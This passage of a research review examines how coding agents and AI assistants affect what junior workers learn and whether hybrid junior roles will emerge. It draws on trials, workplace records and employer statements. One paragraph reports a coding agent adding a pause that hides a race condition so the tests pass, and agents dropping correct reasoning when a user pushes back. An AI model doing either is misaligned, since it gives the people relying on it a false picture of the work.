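|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix errors, again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |
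| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

Weighted by group size, the first three groups averaged about 33% and the last three about 69%, which is roughly what people scored without AI. That 69% is encouraging for hybrid roles, as is the fact that people in the last group let AI write the code and still learned how it worked. But that group had only two people. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, so the high scorers may have been better or more curious programmers.

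The overall result is more reliable than the comparison between groups because Shen and Tamkin assigned AI at random. The estimated loss of 0.74 standard deviations is still imprecise. With 26 people in each group, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3. An earlier pilot with 20 people found an even larger loss, though its AI group also worked significantly faster.

Anthropic calls the participants mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years and only four for three years or less. The trial therefore shows how fairly experienced programmers handle something new. They were also told to work as fast as possible and had no reason to remember Trio the next day, so a junior who will have to maintain the code might take more care. But Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, since an agent's user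 doesn't even have to work out what to ask.

### Results over weeks and years

The closest follow-ups use other tasks. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with simulated AI help available on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when they had to give up less to get it, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. Some of that difference may exist because the people who chose to ask needed more help to begin with. In *AI-coding tools could be breaking the junior engineer pipeline*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports a study from the Australian university UNSW in which students with AI scored higher but retained less. The BCG consultants who did data science with ChatGPT had likewise learned no more than their colleagues.

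Results from whole courses are less discouraging. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of 1,069 students who learned programming with or without AI. In exams that allowed AI, the students who had learned with it scored 0.76 standard deviations higher. In exams without AI, they scored 0.06 lower, with a plausible range from 0.36 lower to 0.24 higher. On average, learning with AI made little or no difference to what students could do alone. An average loss as large as the Trio trial's would fall well outside that range.

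Both results can be right. Students on a course have weeks to practice, a teacher, and an exam they know is coming, while the Trio programmers had half an hour and were in a hurry. But only four of the ten studies were proper experiments, most lasted less than ten weeks, and some of the students were still in school. None covers people learning on the job.

The longest record comes from Codeforces, a website where programmers practice and compete. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 of its users from 2018 to 2025 and looked for signs of AI use in how they practiced. Among most users, those with stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly. This pattern did not hold for users who also appeared on the rosters of two elite programming contests. Among newer users who reached one of these contests, the International Collegiate Programming Contest, those who shifted more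 toward AI-style practice tended to perform better without AI.

Selection probably explains this result. Contestants have to be good without AI to qualify, which excludes people who used it to avoid practice and leaves those who used it to practice better. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the researchers didn't assign AI use at random and had to infer who was using it. Still, it gives employers a reason to test some skills without AI, even for a job that involves using AI all day.

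*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why better evidence is hard to get. Experiments can test what people can do without AI, but only for small groups and short periods. AI companies' usage records cover vast numbers of people but don't show what those people could do without the tool.

There is fairly good evidence that people who hand a new task to AI learn less from it over the next hour. Over a course of several weeks, the average effect is close to zero, and how students use AI probably matters more than whether they have it. No study has yet followed juniors who learned with AI into senior posts. Someone who started work when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 has had only four years to reach a senior post, and for most of that time the tools could do much less than they can now.

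### What junior developers describe

Three interview studies from 2026 give some idea of what juniors do with AI at work. In *Verification-Conditioned Use*, Bastos and Ribeiro (2026) interviewed 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil with four months to two years of experience. In deciding whether to use AI, these juniors gave more weight to whether they could check the result than to the deadline or the difficulty of the task. One of them said, "I only use AI for things I already know how to do."

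That rule is sensible and answers part of Bainbridge's objection, since a junior who follows it never has to approve work she can't judge. But it also prevents her from using AI for work above her level, which the hybrid role is supposed to help her reach. She still has to learn each new kind of work without AI first.

Juniors may also find it easier to state the rule than to follow it. In *From Junior to Senior*, Feng, Yun and Wang (2026) watched ten juniors in the United States, none with more than a year of full-time experience, try to fix a faulty web application. The juniors had 30 minutes and could use Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Five senior engineers had helped choose the task because it called for tacit knowledge. The researchers had hidden the application's error messages so that the juniors couldn't just paste them into the agent.

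From these sessions and their interviews, Feng and colleagues concluded that juniors and seniors behave alike on familiar work, giving AI small, specific tasks. On unfamiliar work, juniors tended to either rely too much on the agent or avoid it out of caution. When the agent made things up, they had little intuition to help them correct it. Seniors used it more selectively, to generate ideas or do low-level tasks. Company policy also limited what everyone could do with AI, regardless of personal preference.

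Juniors in the US study asked AI basic questions but still went to colleagues to understand why a system worked as it did. They also described impostor syndrome and little sense of accomplishment. The Brazilian juniors felt more capable with AI but felt less ownership of their work, and they tended to deny that they themselves depended on it. Bastos and Ribeiro describe a "formative paradox" in which AI makes learning shallower just as employers, in the juniors' view, have started to demand critical judgment.

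The seniors Feng and colleagues interviewed still expected juniors to grow through trial and error, by building a mental picture of how a system works and by learning to deal with people. They also saw it as their own job to put AI's output in context and criticize it. In South Korea, juniors may be losing the work that allowed for trial and error. For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) interviewed six senior engineers there, along with eight students and recent graduates who hadn't yet started work. They found that seniors now give AI the small fixes and routine features they once handed to new hires. This fits the senior–AI complementarity that Rost and Stephany describe.

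Yu and Moon add that AI has become so normal in university classes that a student can't easily choose to struggle without it. They also found that seniors and juniors see the problem differently enough that neither group is likely to fix it alone.

Interviews can show what people experience and believe, but not whether their skills have changed, because juniors may misjudge how much they have learned or how much they depend on AI. The three studies cover 47 people in total, many of whom the researchers found through personal contacts or LinkedIn. None of the juniors in Yu and Moon's study had a junior job yet, so they couldn't describe one from experience. Researchers watched juniors work only in the thirty-minute task, which had no comparison group working without AI.

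### How much the old work taught

Supporters of hybrid roles can reply that the old way of learning wasn't as good as people remember. Osmani writes that almost all his judgment came from thousands of repetitions of boilerplate and bug fixes. He may be right about himself, but people who did the same work and learned little from it are less likely to write essays about it. No study measured how much juniors learned from routine work before AI, so nobody knows how much juniors in hybrid roles would have to learn to match it.

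The Trio trial offers some support for this reply. In the pilot, people without AI spent a lot of time on details of Python unrelated to Trio, such as how to format text, so Shen and Tamkin gave everyone hints about these in the main trial. Even then, the most common errors were things like mistyped names, which people quickly corrected. People who typed out the AI's code by hand also scored about the same as those who pasted it. Some drudgery evidently teaches very little, and in Ide's model of mentoring, automating tasks that teach novices nothing does no harm.

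But research on learning suggests that some of the struggle was useful. Yu and Moon draw on Manu Kapur's work on "productive failure," which found that people who try an unfamiliar problem and fail before being taught the answer understand it better than people who are taught first. The psychologist Robert Bjork similarly described "desirable difficulties," which slow people down at first but help them remember later. On this view, quick early success can be a sign that someone is learning less.

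An ideal assistant would fix mistyped names and leave the junior to work through errors that come from misunderstanding. An agent that fixes everything removes both kinds of error. A beginner can't easily separate them herself, because she often learns which errors were worth working through only after she has solved them.

### AI as a tutor

The more hopeful reply is that AI can teach juniors as well as do the work. They can ask it questions at any hour, as often as they like, without worrying about looking stupid. AI companies already offer modes for learning, including ChatGPT's Study Mode and a learning mode in Anthropic's Claude Code.

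There is some evidence that an AI system's design affects how much people learn from it. *AI Cosmos* (2026) compared an AI system built for teaching with an ordinary assistant. Learners who used the teaching system had larger immediate gains, by 0.56 standard deviations (plausible range 0.10 to 1.05). Its advantage over an ordinary AI model told to act as a teacher was smaller, at 0.34 standard deviations, and could be due to chance. These comparisons show that some AI teaches better than other AI, but not that a junior learns more with it than she would from a colleague or from working alone, or that she still remembers the material a month later.

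Juniors also have to choose the slower route. In the Trio trial it took only slightly longer: people who asked AI only about concepts took 22 minutes, and those who had it write everything took 19.5. With a current agent the difference would probably be much larger. A junior with a deadline has a strong reason to accept the finished code, intending to read it later. Several people in the AI group said afterward that they wished they had paid more attention to how Trio worked.

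### Pairing juniors with experienced engineers

If employers can't rely on juniors to make that choice under pressure, they could make it part of the job. *Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI*, by Mark Russinovich and Hanselman, offers the most developed proposal. Both work at Microsoft, Russinovich as chief technology officer of its cloud business, Azure. They argue that coding agents give senior engineers an "AI boost" but impose an "AI drag" on beginners, who don't know enough to steer the agents or check their work.

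Russinovich and Hanselman give the example of a program that crashed because of a race condition, a fault in which operations sometimes happen in the wrong order. The agent inserted a short pause, which can make the crash rarer without removing its cause, so the tests may pass and a beginner may think the problem is solved. Questioning the agent isn't a reliable check either. It gave up its explanation when an engineer challenged it, but Russinovich and Hanselman warn that agents also abandon correct reasoning when a user objects.

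Their solution borrows from nursing, where a new nurse works alongside an experienced one called a preceptor. It has four main parts:

- Companies keep hiring beginners and accept that they will reduce a team's output at first.
- Each preceptor takes on three to five juniors for at least a year, and they work together on real products.
- Juniors take part in prompting, debugging and reviewing, while the preceptor explains the reasoning that she would normally keep to herself.
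- The coding assistant has a mode for beginners that asks questions before it writes code and keeps track of what they find difficult. Preceptors can read the chat logs.

Feng and colleagues suggest something similar for ordinary code reviews, in which juniors would explain their most important prompts as well as their code. Osmani advises juniors who have to manage by themselves to keep a log of every mistake an agent makes, build something substantial by hand, and grade fifty pieces of agent-written code against their own standards. Bainbridge similarly suggested in 1983 letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift.

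These ideas fit the evidence on learning reasonably well, since they all make the junior think before she sees or accepts an answer. Their weak point is cost. LeadDev's *A model for growing the next generation of developers* (2026) reports that Russinovich and Hanselman expect adoption to be difficult, because mentoring would slow development and could be hard to justify to investors. Hospitals pay for preceptors partly because nurses who leave are expensive to replace. A software company gets the same benefit only if its juniors stay, which is the problem Becker described.

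The proposal would also support fewer junior posts than the old system. Russinovich and Hanselman say teams commonly had about ten juniors for each technical lead. A preceptor would have three to five juniors, and only some senior engineers would be preceptors. They say the purpose of junior hiring changes from adding to output to replacing seniors.

Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University are trying the idea in a program called PRAISE. In Microsoft's announcement, *What will new developers do when AI writes the code?* (Jaloza, 2026), Russinovich and Hanselman say the goal isn't to keep newcomers coding "as though AI never arrived." Williams (2026) reports in *Microsoft and CMU Team Up To Train Early Career Software Engineers* that selected Microsoft engineers work with preceptors and can take online university courses alongside their jobs. The first participants began their courses this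 semester, and neither organization has published measured results.

To show that PRAISE works, the program would need to test what juniors can catch and fix without AI, and compare them with similar juniors who had no preceptor. Satisfied participants and good performance reviews won't be enough, because AI can make a junior's output look good whether or not she has learned anything. Microsoft could make this comparison by offering places at random, just as it randomly gave some of its developers access to Copilot in 2022.

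## Records from workplaces where AI tools are in use

Microsoft's mentoring program has no measured results yet, but other employers have used AI long enough to have records of it in their support chats, ledgers and code. If hybrid roles are emerging, these records should show juniors, not just more senior staff, moving from first-pass work to directing and checking AI. Companies that sell AI tools supplied much of the data, so it matters who provided each set of records and who paid for the analysis.

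### Customer support

In the best-known study, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond examined customer support staff who received a conversational AI assistant. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of research on AI in software product management, gives the number of staff as 5,179. Newer and less skilled staff resolved more problems and had more satisfied customers, while the most skilled and experienced gained little. According to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), staff received the assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting.

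The job changed little. Staff still dealt with customers' problems, now with an assistant to help them. The study is therefore better evidence that novices can more quickly become good at the existing job than that they moved up to a different one. The closest sign that staff took on harder work is that customers asked for a manager less often. Staff may have settled more of the difficult cases themselves, or customers may have been in a better mood.

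Fewer people quit after the assistant was introduced. In Bessen's formula for the Lowell mills, training yields a higher return when workers stay longer. But when better jobs keep juniors from leaving, there can be fewer openings for new ones. A support center with 1,000 posts that loses 40% of its staff each year has to hire 400 people, while one that loses 30% has to hire only 300.

An AI tool can also slow some workers down even when it produces an average gain. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports an experiment with support staff at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, and divides them into five groups. Using AI cut response times by about 12% in one group but lengthened them by about 9% in another, where the share of customers who came back within ten minutes also rose by 3.5 percentage points.

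### Accountants

Accounting gives clearer evidence that tasks are shifting. In *Human + AI in Accounting*, Choi and Xie (2025) surveyed 277 accountants and analyzed records from 79 small and mid-sized firms. The records came from a company that sells AI accounting software. According to Choi and Xie's *Generative AI in Financial Reporting*, the software classifies transactions, reconciles accounts and records accruals (income and costs booked before money changes hands). Junior accountants have traditionally done much of this work.

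Accountants who used AI moved 8.5% of their time, or about three and a half hours of a 40-hour week, from routine processing to more valuable tasks, according to WICPA's *AI can cut monthly financial close time by 7.5 days, study finds* (2026). Trullion, which sells accounting software, says the time went to talking with clients, quality assurance and analysis. The firms' ledgers also became 12% more detailed, and the firms closed their monthly books 7.5 days sooner. The shift in accountants' time was much smaller than in the illustrative week earlier, where AI freed half of a junior programmer's hours.

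The study's most quoted figure, that accountants who use AI support 55% more clients a week, is weaker evidence. It compares users with non-users, and busy accountants may have had more reason to adopt the software. Users also billed more hours, so some of the extra clients may be due to extra work.

Stanford GSB, the business school where Choi teaches, reports that senior accountants stepped in when the software's confidence dropped. Junior staff were more likely to accept its output at face value, even when it had flagged an entry as uncertain, and they gained less as a result. This is discouraging for hybrid junior roles because knowing where to look is usually the hard part of checking, and the software had already identified the doubtful entries.

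Choi and Xie conclude that accountants are still essential for supervising AI and handling unusual cases. CFO Dive reports that 62% of accountants worry about errors. But the accountants who supervise AI well learned accounting before the software arrived. MIT Sloan, where Xie teaches, says it is an open question how firms should prepare accountants who have never done the work without AI.

### Copilot and Cursor

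Two studies of programmers appear to contradict each other. In *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024) studied how GitHub Copilot affected developers of open-source software, which anyone can read and modify. GitHub had given free access to developers of highly ranked projects. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers followed 187,000 developers, some with free access and some without, from a year before Copilot's launch to two years after.

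Developers with Copilot spent more of their effort on coding and cut project management activities by 24.9%. They also worked alone more and tried more new things. The shift was larger among developers of lower ability. In GitHub's *Inside the research*, Hoffmann says the effects were strongest in the first year. Harvard Business School paid for part of the study by Hoffmann and colleagues. One author works at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and another works at GitHub.

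Contrary to what supporters of the hybrid role predict, developers did more hands-on production and less coordination, and the least able developers shifted the most.

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago reached a different conclusion after studying a later tool, the agent in the Cursor code editor. He thinks agents may shift programming from typing code to instructing agents and evaluating their work. LeadDev reports that nearly two-thirds of developers' first messages asked the agent to write code. The rest asked it to explain an error, interpret existing code or draw up a plan. Experienced developers were more likely to begin with a plan.

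The differences by experience were small. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* reports that for each additional standard deviation of work experience, developers were 1.6 percentage points more likely to plan before asking for code and 0.8 points less likely to ask for an explanation. Plushcap, summarizing Cursor's own account of the study, reports that developers accepted the agent's code at a 6% higher rate for each standard deviation of experience. It also reports that organizations merged 39% more pull requests once they had the agent.

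The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they covered different tools and settings. Copilot at first completed code as the developer typed. This made coding easier but left the developer doing it, and people tend to do more of a task when it gets easier. An agent writes the code, so the person gives instructions and evaluates the result. An open-source developer can also neglect project management if she finds coding more fun, whereas an employee's manager will probably notice if the employee does the same. Hoffmann and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence about agents, but it shows that AI doesn't automatically push people toward supervisory work.

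A company that tracks only how often its staff accept AI output can't tell whether a high rate comes from clear requests or careless checking. The junior accountants accepted too much because they didn't question the software. Experienced developers may accept more because they asked for the right thing from the start, and RDEL notes that people who planned first also accepted more code.

### Planning and execution in Claude Code

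Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how people divide work with an agent. It analyzes about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A Claude model read the transcripts, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the person or the agent.

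On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. A typical session had about four rounds, and each of the person's messages set off around ten actions by the agent. A single session is therefore both automation and complementary use, because the agent replaces the person at writing code and helps her carry out a plan that is mostly hers.

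That is close to the division of labor in a hybrid role, and it worked much less well for novices.

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's actions per message | 5 | 12 |
| Words the agent wrote per message | 600 | 3,200 |
| Troubled sessions that still ended in verified success | 4% | 15% |

Anthropic counted a session as a verified success only if there was hard evidence of success, such as passing tests. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for people rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code written 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

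Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, and people with a working grasp of a subject did nearly as well as experts, which is encouraging for graduates. Coding experience also mattered less than expected. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other occupations. Anthropic's example of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a reconciliation program has to enforce.

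The ratings are partly circular, however. One sign of expertise was whether the person corrected Claude or Claude corrected the person, so a session that went badly could make someone look like a novice. The ratings also apply to one task at a time, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner. Anthropic sells the tool, used its own model to make the judgments, and could not see whether anybody later used the code.

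The share of sessions spent fixing broken code also fell from 33% to 19% in seven months, while the share spent on writing and data analysis doubled to about 20%. If agents now leave fewer faults for people to fix, that is good for output, but junior programmers have traditionally started by fixing small faults.

### Much more code, slightly more software

Paying someone to direct an agent is worthwhile for an employer only if the work produces something useful. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers as they adopted three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until they finish. Microsoft supplied confidential records of Copilot use. Institutes at Wharton and in Chicago helped fund the research.

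Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a similar developer from exactly one year earlier, because so many developers now use AI privately that a current comparison group would not be clean. They measured output mainly in commits, which are sets of related code changes that a developer saves together. Autocomplete raised commits by about 40%. Adding the first kind of agent brought the total gain to 140%, and adding the second brought it to 180%. But releases, the finished versions that users can install, rose by only 30%.

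| Stage | Output with autocomplete alone | Output with all three generations |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3.3 times | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 1.5 times | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 1.4 times | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 1.1 times | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.1 times | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |

The table compares output with the level before adoption. More verbose code may account for some of the increase in lines, but it can't explain why commits rose so much more than releases. Some of the gain may also come from people adopting tools when they are about to be busy. To check this, Demirer and colleagues looked at Docker, a popular tool without AI, and found that commits rose by 23% after developers adopted it, compared with 109% for the first kind of agent.

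### Why human work limits the gain

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, including review, coordination and design decisions. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one of these inputs can replace the other. If it were high, more code could make up for a shortage of reviewers. If it were zero, a stage would produce more only if it got more of both. They estimate it at 0.25, which is close to zero.

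Suppose AI multiplies the work arriving at a stage by A, while people put in the same effort as before. With their estimates, the stage's own output grows by a factor of

(0.75 × A^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Incoming work has a weight of 0.75 and human effort has a weight of 0.25. The exponent of −3 comes from the elasticity of 0.25, as (0.25 − 1)/0.25. Doubling the incoming work raises output by 43%. A tenfold increase raises it by 59%, and even an unlimited supply of code would not raise it further than that. Each later stage, up to the release, loses part of the remaining gain.

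The best economic argument for hybrid roles comes from the same model. Before AI, 20% more human effort at one stage would have raised that stage's output by only about 4%. When ten times as much work arrives, the same extra effort adds about 32% of the pre-AI output. An extra hour of competent checking then yields roughly eight times as much as it did before AI, so an employer should want to buy more of it.

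The estimate is rough. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylized, and they fitted it to the autocomplete data and assumed that every stage works the same way. The model doesn't separate review from other human work at each stage. Agents raised the number of pull requests by more than the model predicts, because they can assemble pull requests themselves. Demirer and colleagues expect the human bottleneck to keep moving up the chain as AI improves.

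Juniors benefit only if they can supply the scarce effort, and only useful hours count in the model. If a senior has to reread a change that a junior approved, the junior has added nothing to the supply of review. The accounting and Claude Code records suggest that beginners often aren't ready to review changes alone, and in the Trio experiment people who learned with AI fell furthest behind on debugging. A junior could still reduce the senior's load by reproducing faults, trying out a change or writing down what it is meant to do, but an agent can attempt these tasks too.

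In the earlier worked example, junior jobs survived only if customers bought a lot more output. Demirer and colleagues found that new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. People may need more time to discover the new apps. The data also exclude software that companies build for themselves or sell to other businesses, where demand could be stronger.

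### A company that ran short of reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis or writing.

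It reached the target in ten months, with the average active developer going from 21 pull requests a month to 44. He and his colleagues estimate that a developer's output rose by about 12% when she started using AI and reached about 1.5 times its old level as she used it more. They can't say how much of the remaining increase came from AI. The new pull requests were larger than the old ones, so people weren't just splitting up their work to hit the target.

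Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. By the logic of the previous model, this was the moment to add human checking. The company did add some, but it mostly turned to AI:

- The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.
- The share that got an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.
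- The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

The total number of pull requests had tripled, so people still reviewed more than twice as many as before, but much of the extra human review consisted of approvals without comment. A shortage of review doesn't have to create jobs for reviewers, because an employer can automate the review or look less closely, and this one did both.

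So far, the increase in output doesn't seem to have lowered the quality of the company's code. He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that developers later reversed, and no sign that AI-written code needed more follow-up fixes. Those measures would miss damage that takes longer to appear, such as code that nobody on the team understands. Still, managers who see output double and reversals stay flat have little reason to hire juniors as extra reviewers.

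The company's job records also let He and colleagues compare seniority levels.

| Level | Developers | Rise in pull requests after adopting AI |
|---|---|---|
| Below senior | 163 | 27% |
| Senior | 110 | 42% |
| Staff | 55 | 39% |
| Principal | 16 | 38% |
| Management | 42 | 86% |

The differences between the four engineering levels could easily be due to chance, so these data don't show the extra gains for juniors that some experiments found. Managers gained most, and He and colleagues think AI let people who had written little code contribute more. This fits Rost and Stephany's description of senior–AI complementarity, in which senior people use AI to do work they might otherwise have given to junior staff.

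### Reviewers' own accounts

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) is a study of how reviewers say their work has changed. The researchers interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed another 2,590 in July and August. Three of the four authors work at Microsoft, and Newman did the research as an intern there.

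Of the developers who answered the question, 71% said their reviews now focus more on higher-level matters such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. A majority also said they put more effort into checking that a change solves the right problem. This is the most direct workplace evidence that work shifts toward higher-level tasks, but it is self-reported and comes mostly from experienced staff, as the typical respondent had worked for ten years.

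Of the same developers, 62% said that review exchanges with the people who wrote the code felt less like mentoring than before, while 19% disagreed. Half said that review had become less useful for learning new ways to code. One interviewee no longer felt he was developing engineers through his comments, because the comments went straight into the other developer's AI tool: "I'm just a pass through back to these LLMs."

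Of the reviewers asked, 49% said that authors were unable to explain their own changes more often than before AI, and 26% said less often. Another interviewee thought that code with subtle faults was a bigger problem when the author didn't know the system well, as with junior engineers or people from other teams. Such code can pass every test and still cause trouble elsewhere. Reviewers used to read a trusted colleague's code more quickly, but one said he now has to treat every change as though an intern had written it.

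People who used AI for review found it as hard to keep up as those who didn't, or slightly harder, perhaps because those with the most to review were the first to try it. Newman and colleagues found more support for having people check their own code, by hand or with AI, before anyone else sees it. More than a quarter of respondents named this among the two most helpful changes to how their teams work. Such checks would give juniors regular practice at reviewing code, and a senior would see how well they had done it.

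Only 209 of the 2,590 people surveyed had never reviewed code before AI-written changes became common. Newman and colleagues say it is still largely unknown whether people without that experience come to understand a codebase as well as earlier reviewers did.

### Who gains depends on the measure of experience

The workplace studies disagree about whether beginners gain most, and part of the reason is that they define a beginner differently.

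| Workplace | Measure of experience | Who gained or changed most |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support with an assistant | Time in the job and skill | Newer and less skilled staff |
| Open-source projects with Copilot | Ability | Less able developers |
| GitHub, all three generations of tools | Coding activity before adoption | Less active developers |
| Accounting firms with AI software | Job level | Senior staff |
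| Organizations using Cursor's agent | Work experience | More experienced developers |
| Claude Code | Grasp of the task, as rated by Claude | More expert users |
| Company with the doubling target | Job level | Managers |

Broadly, less experienced people gained most from tools that helped them while they worked, and more experienced people from tools that did the work and left them to direct and check it. Ide and Talamàs's model predicts this pattern, which is bad for hybrid junior roles because they depend on juniors directing and checking a tool's work.

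The GitHub data appear to be the exception. The least active quarter of developers raised their commits by 217% with the first kind of agent, compared with 62% for the most active quarter. But Demirer and colleagues could see only public projects, so they would count an engineer with twenty years' experience as inactive if she did all her serious work in private code, and a student who posted exercises every day as very active.

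Job level is a more relevant measure, but it is still imprecise. The lowest level in He and colleagues' data includes everyone below senior engineer, so a new graduate and someone with four years' experience can fall into the same group. To find out whether juniors' tasks are changing, researchers would need to link records of AI use to hiring dates and look separately at people in their first two years.

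Selection also makes the comparisons harder. At the company He and colleagues studied, early adopters were already far more productive than other developers before they had AI. Simply comparing users with non-users would have attributed that existing difference to AI, so the researchers compared each developer's productivity with that developer's earlier level and adjusted for changes that affected everyone. Even then, the estimated gain from adoption ranged from about 14% to 42%, depending on the method. The company also did not limit spending on AI tools, and He and colleagues regard their results as closer to an upper bound than an average.

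The last kind of selection affects juniors most. All these records describe people who already had the job or were already using the tool. If an employer hired three graduates instead of five because of its gains from AI, the two it turned away would not appear in its chats, ledgers or code.

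## What employers say they are doing with junior roles

Employers know how many people they hired and why. Many have described their plans for junior staff in 2026, publicly or in surveys, but they usually give more detail about how the work is changing than about how many jobs there will be.

### IBM's rewritten jobs

In February 2026, IBM's head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, told a conference in New York that the company would triple its US entry-level hiring that year. Constantz reports in *IBM to triple entry-level US hiring with roles recast for AI era* that the plan covered a wide range of departments, including the jobs that AI can supposedly do. LaMoreaux agreed that AI can now do most of the entry-level jobs of two or three years ago, so IBM rewrote those jobs.

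Junior developers used to spend 34 hours a week coding, she said in Axios' *IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring this year because of AI*. Now they work on marketing, visit clients or build new products instead of maintaining old ones. In human resources, juniors used to answer every question from staff. A chatbot now answers first, and juniors step in when it fails, correct its output and talk to managers if necessary. IBM's *The bottom rung returns as AI reshapes entry-level jobs* adds that the company increasingly expects juniors to check AI output for quality and bias.

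The human resources job is close to a hybrid junior role. The developer's job fits less well, because much of the new work involves dealing with clients rather than directing AI. Axios doesn't report how many hours junior developers code now, so the size of the change is unclear. LaMoreaux also said she rewrote the job descriptions to convince IBM's business leaders that beginners were worth paying for, so the descriptions are better evidence of what she wanted the jobs to become than of what juniors do.

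Junior jobs can become richer while their number falls, as IBM's chatbot illustrates. People Matters' *IBM CHRO announces 3x entry-level hiring after $70 billion market value loss* reports that the chatbot resolves about 94% of routine requests. Suppose 100 juniors used to answer these requests. If the remaining 6% take five times as long as the average request did, they would keep 30 people busy. To keep all 100 busy, those requests would have to take almost 17 times as long, or IBM would have to give the juniors other work. IBM says it is giving them other work, but it hasn't said how many juniors the department employs.

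LaMoreaux's main argument for hiring beginners is about cost. A company that stops hiring them may later have to hire mid-level staff from competitors at a 30% premium, and those recruits won't know how the company works. Whether training is cheaper depends on how many juniors stay and for how long. Suppose a mid-level developer costs $150,000 a year, or $45,000 more if hired from a competitor. If training a junior costs $60,000 more than her work brings in, and half the juniors leave as soon as they are trained, the company spends $120,000 for each one it keeps. She then has to stay another two years and eight months before training her becomes cheaper than hiring from a competitor.

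### Whether IBM carried out the plan

IBM declined to say how many people it planned to hire, so tripling could mean going from 300 recruits to 900 or from 3,000 to 9,000. Its definition of "entry-level" also includes career changers and people returning to work, some of whom have years of experience.

The plan was apparently still in place in July, just after IBM's shares had fallen about 25%, their worst drop in 58 years, after weak preliminary results. People Matters reported that the company was pressing ahead but gave no count of hires, and LaMoreaux's remarks about needing a pipeline of talent came from the February conference. No public figure shows whether IBM tripled its hiring.

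IBM's figures for total staff end before the plan began. Its *Data and Policies* reports that the company and its wholly owned subsidiaries employed 282,200 people worldwide in 2023, 270,300 in 2024 and 264,300 in 2025, a fall of 6% in two years. People Matters quotes IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, as saying that total employment has "actually gone up" because automation freed money for other areas. The article doesn't date the remark, and he may have meant a different period, but the company's figures show that employment fell in both 2024 and 2025.

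Krishna had already said in October 2025 that IBM would probably hire more college graduates over the next 12 months than in the past few years. Fore (2026) reports in *IBM is tripling the number of Gen Z entry-level jobs* that the company announced thousands of job cuts a week later. A spokesperson said that, with new hiring, US headcount would stay roughly flat. Both statements could be true. If a company triples its junior hiring while its total headcount stays flat, beginners gain at the expense of other staff. That would be the reverse of seniority-biased change, and an important finding if IBM published the numbers to support it.

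Other decisions will make the forthcoming US figures harder to interpret. In November, IBM said it would stop sponsoring visas and green cards for most of the consulting jobs where it had done so. *Green card, H-1B visa update* (Gooding, 2026) reports that affected workers could move to an IBM job abroad or leave at the end of the year. IBM attributed the decision to the availability of skills and clients' needs. If IBM hires more young Americans in 2027, the increase may therefore have little to do with AI.

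In September IBM's finance chief, Jim Kavanaugh, said in an interview for an IBM series that the company had made $4.5 billion in productivity savings over three years and was on track for $5.5 billion in 2026. *Workforce economics reshapes AI strategy* (Knight, 2026) describes how finance and human resources now decide together whether to keep such gains as profit or reinvest them in growth and people. Junior hiring has to compete with other uses of that money.

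### Goldman Sachs, a London agency and others

In October, a senior Goldman Sachs executive said new workers would manage a "virtual army" of AI from the moment they start (Hale, 2026, *Top Goldman Sachs executive says new workers will be managing 'virtual army'*). This version of the hybrid junior role is bolder than that of Osmani, who expects juniors to start with a single agent. The prediction is about tasks, not how many analysts the bank will hire.

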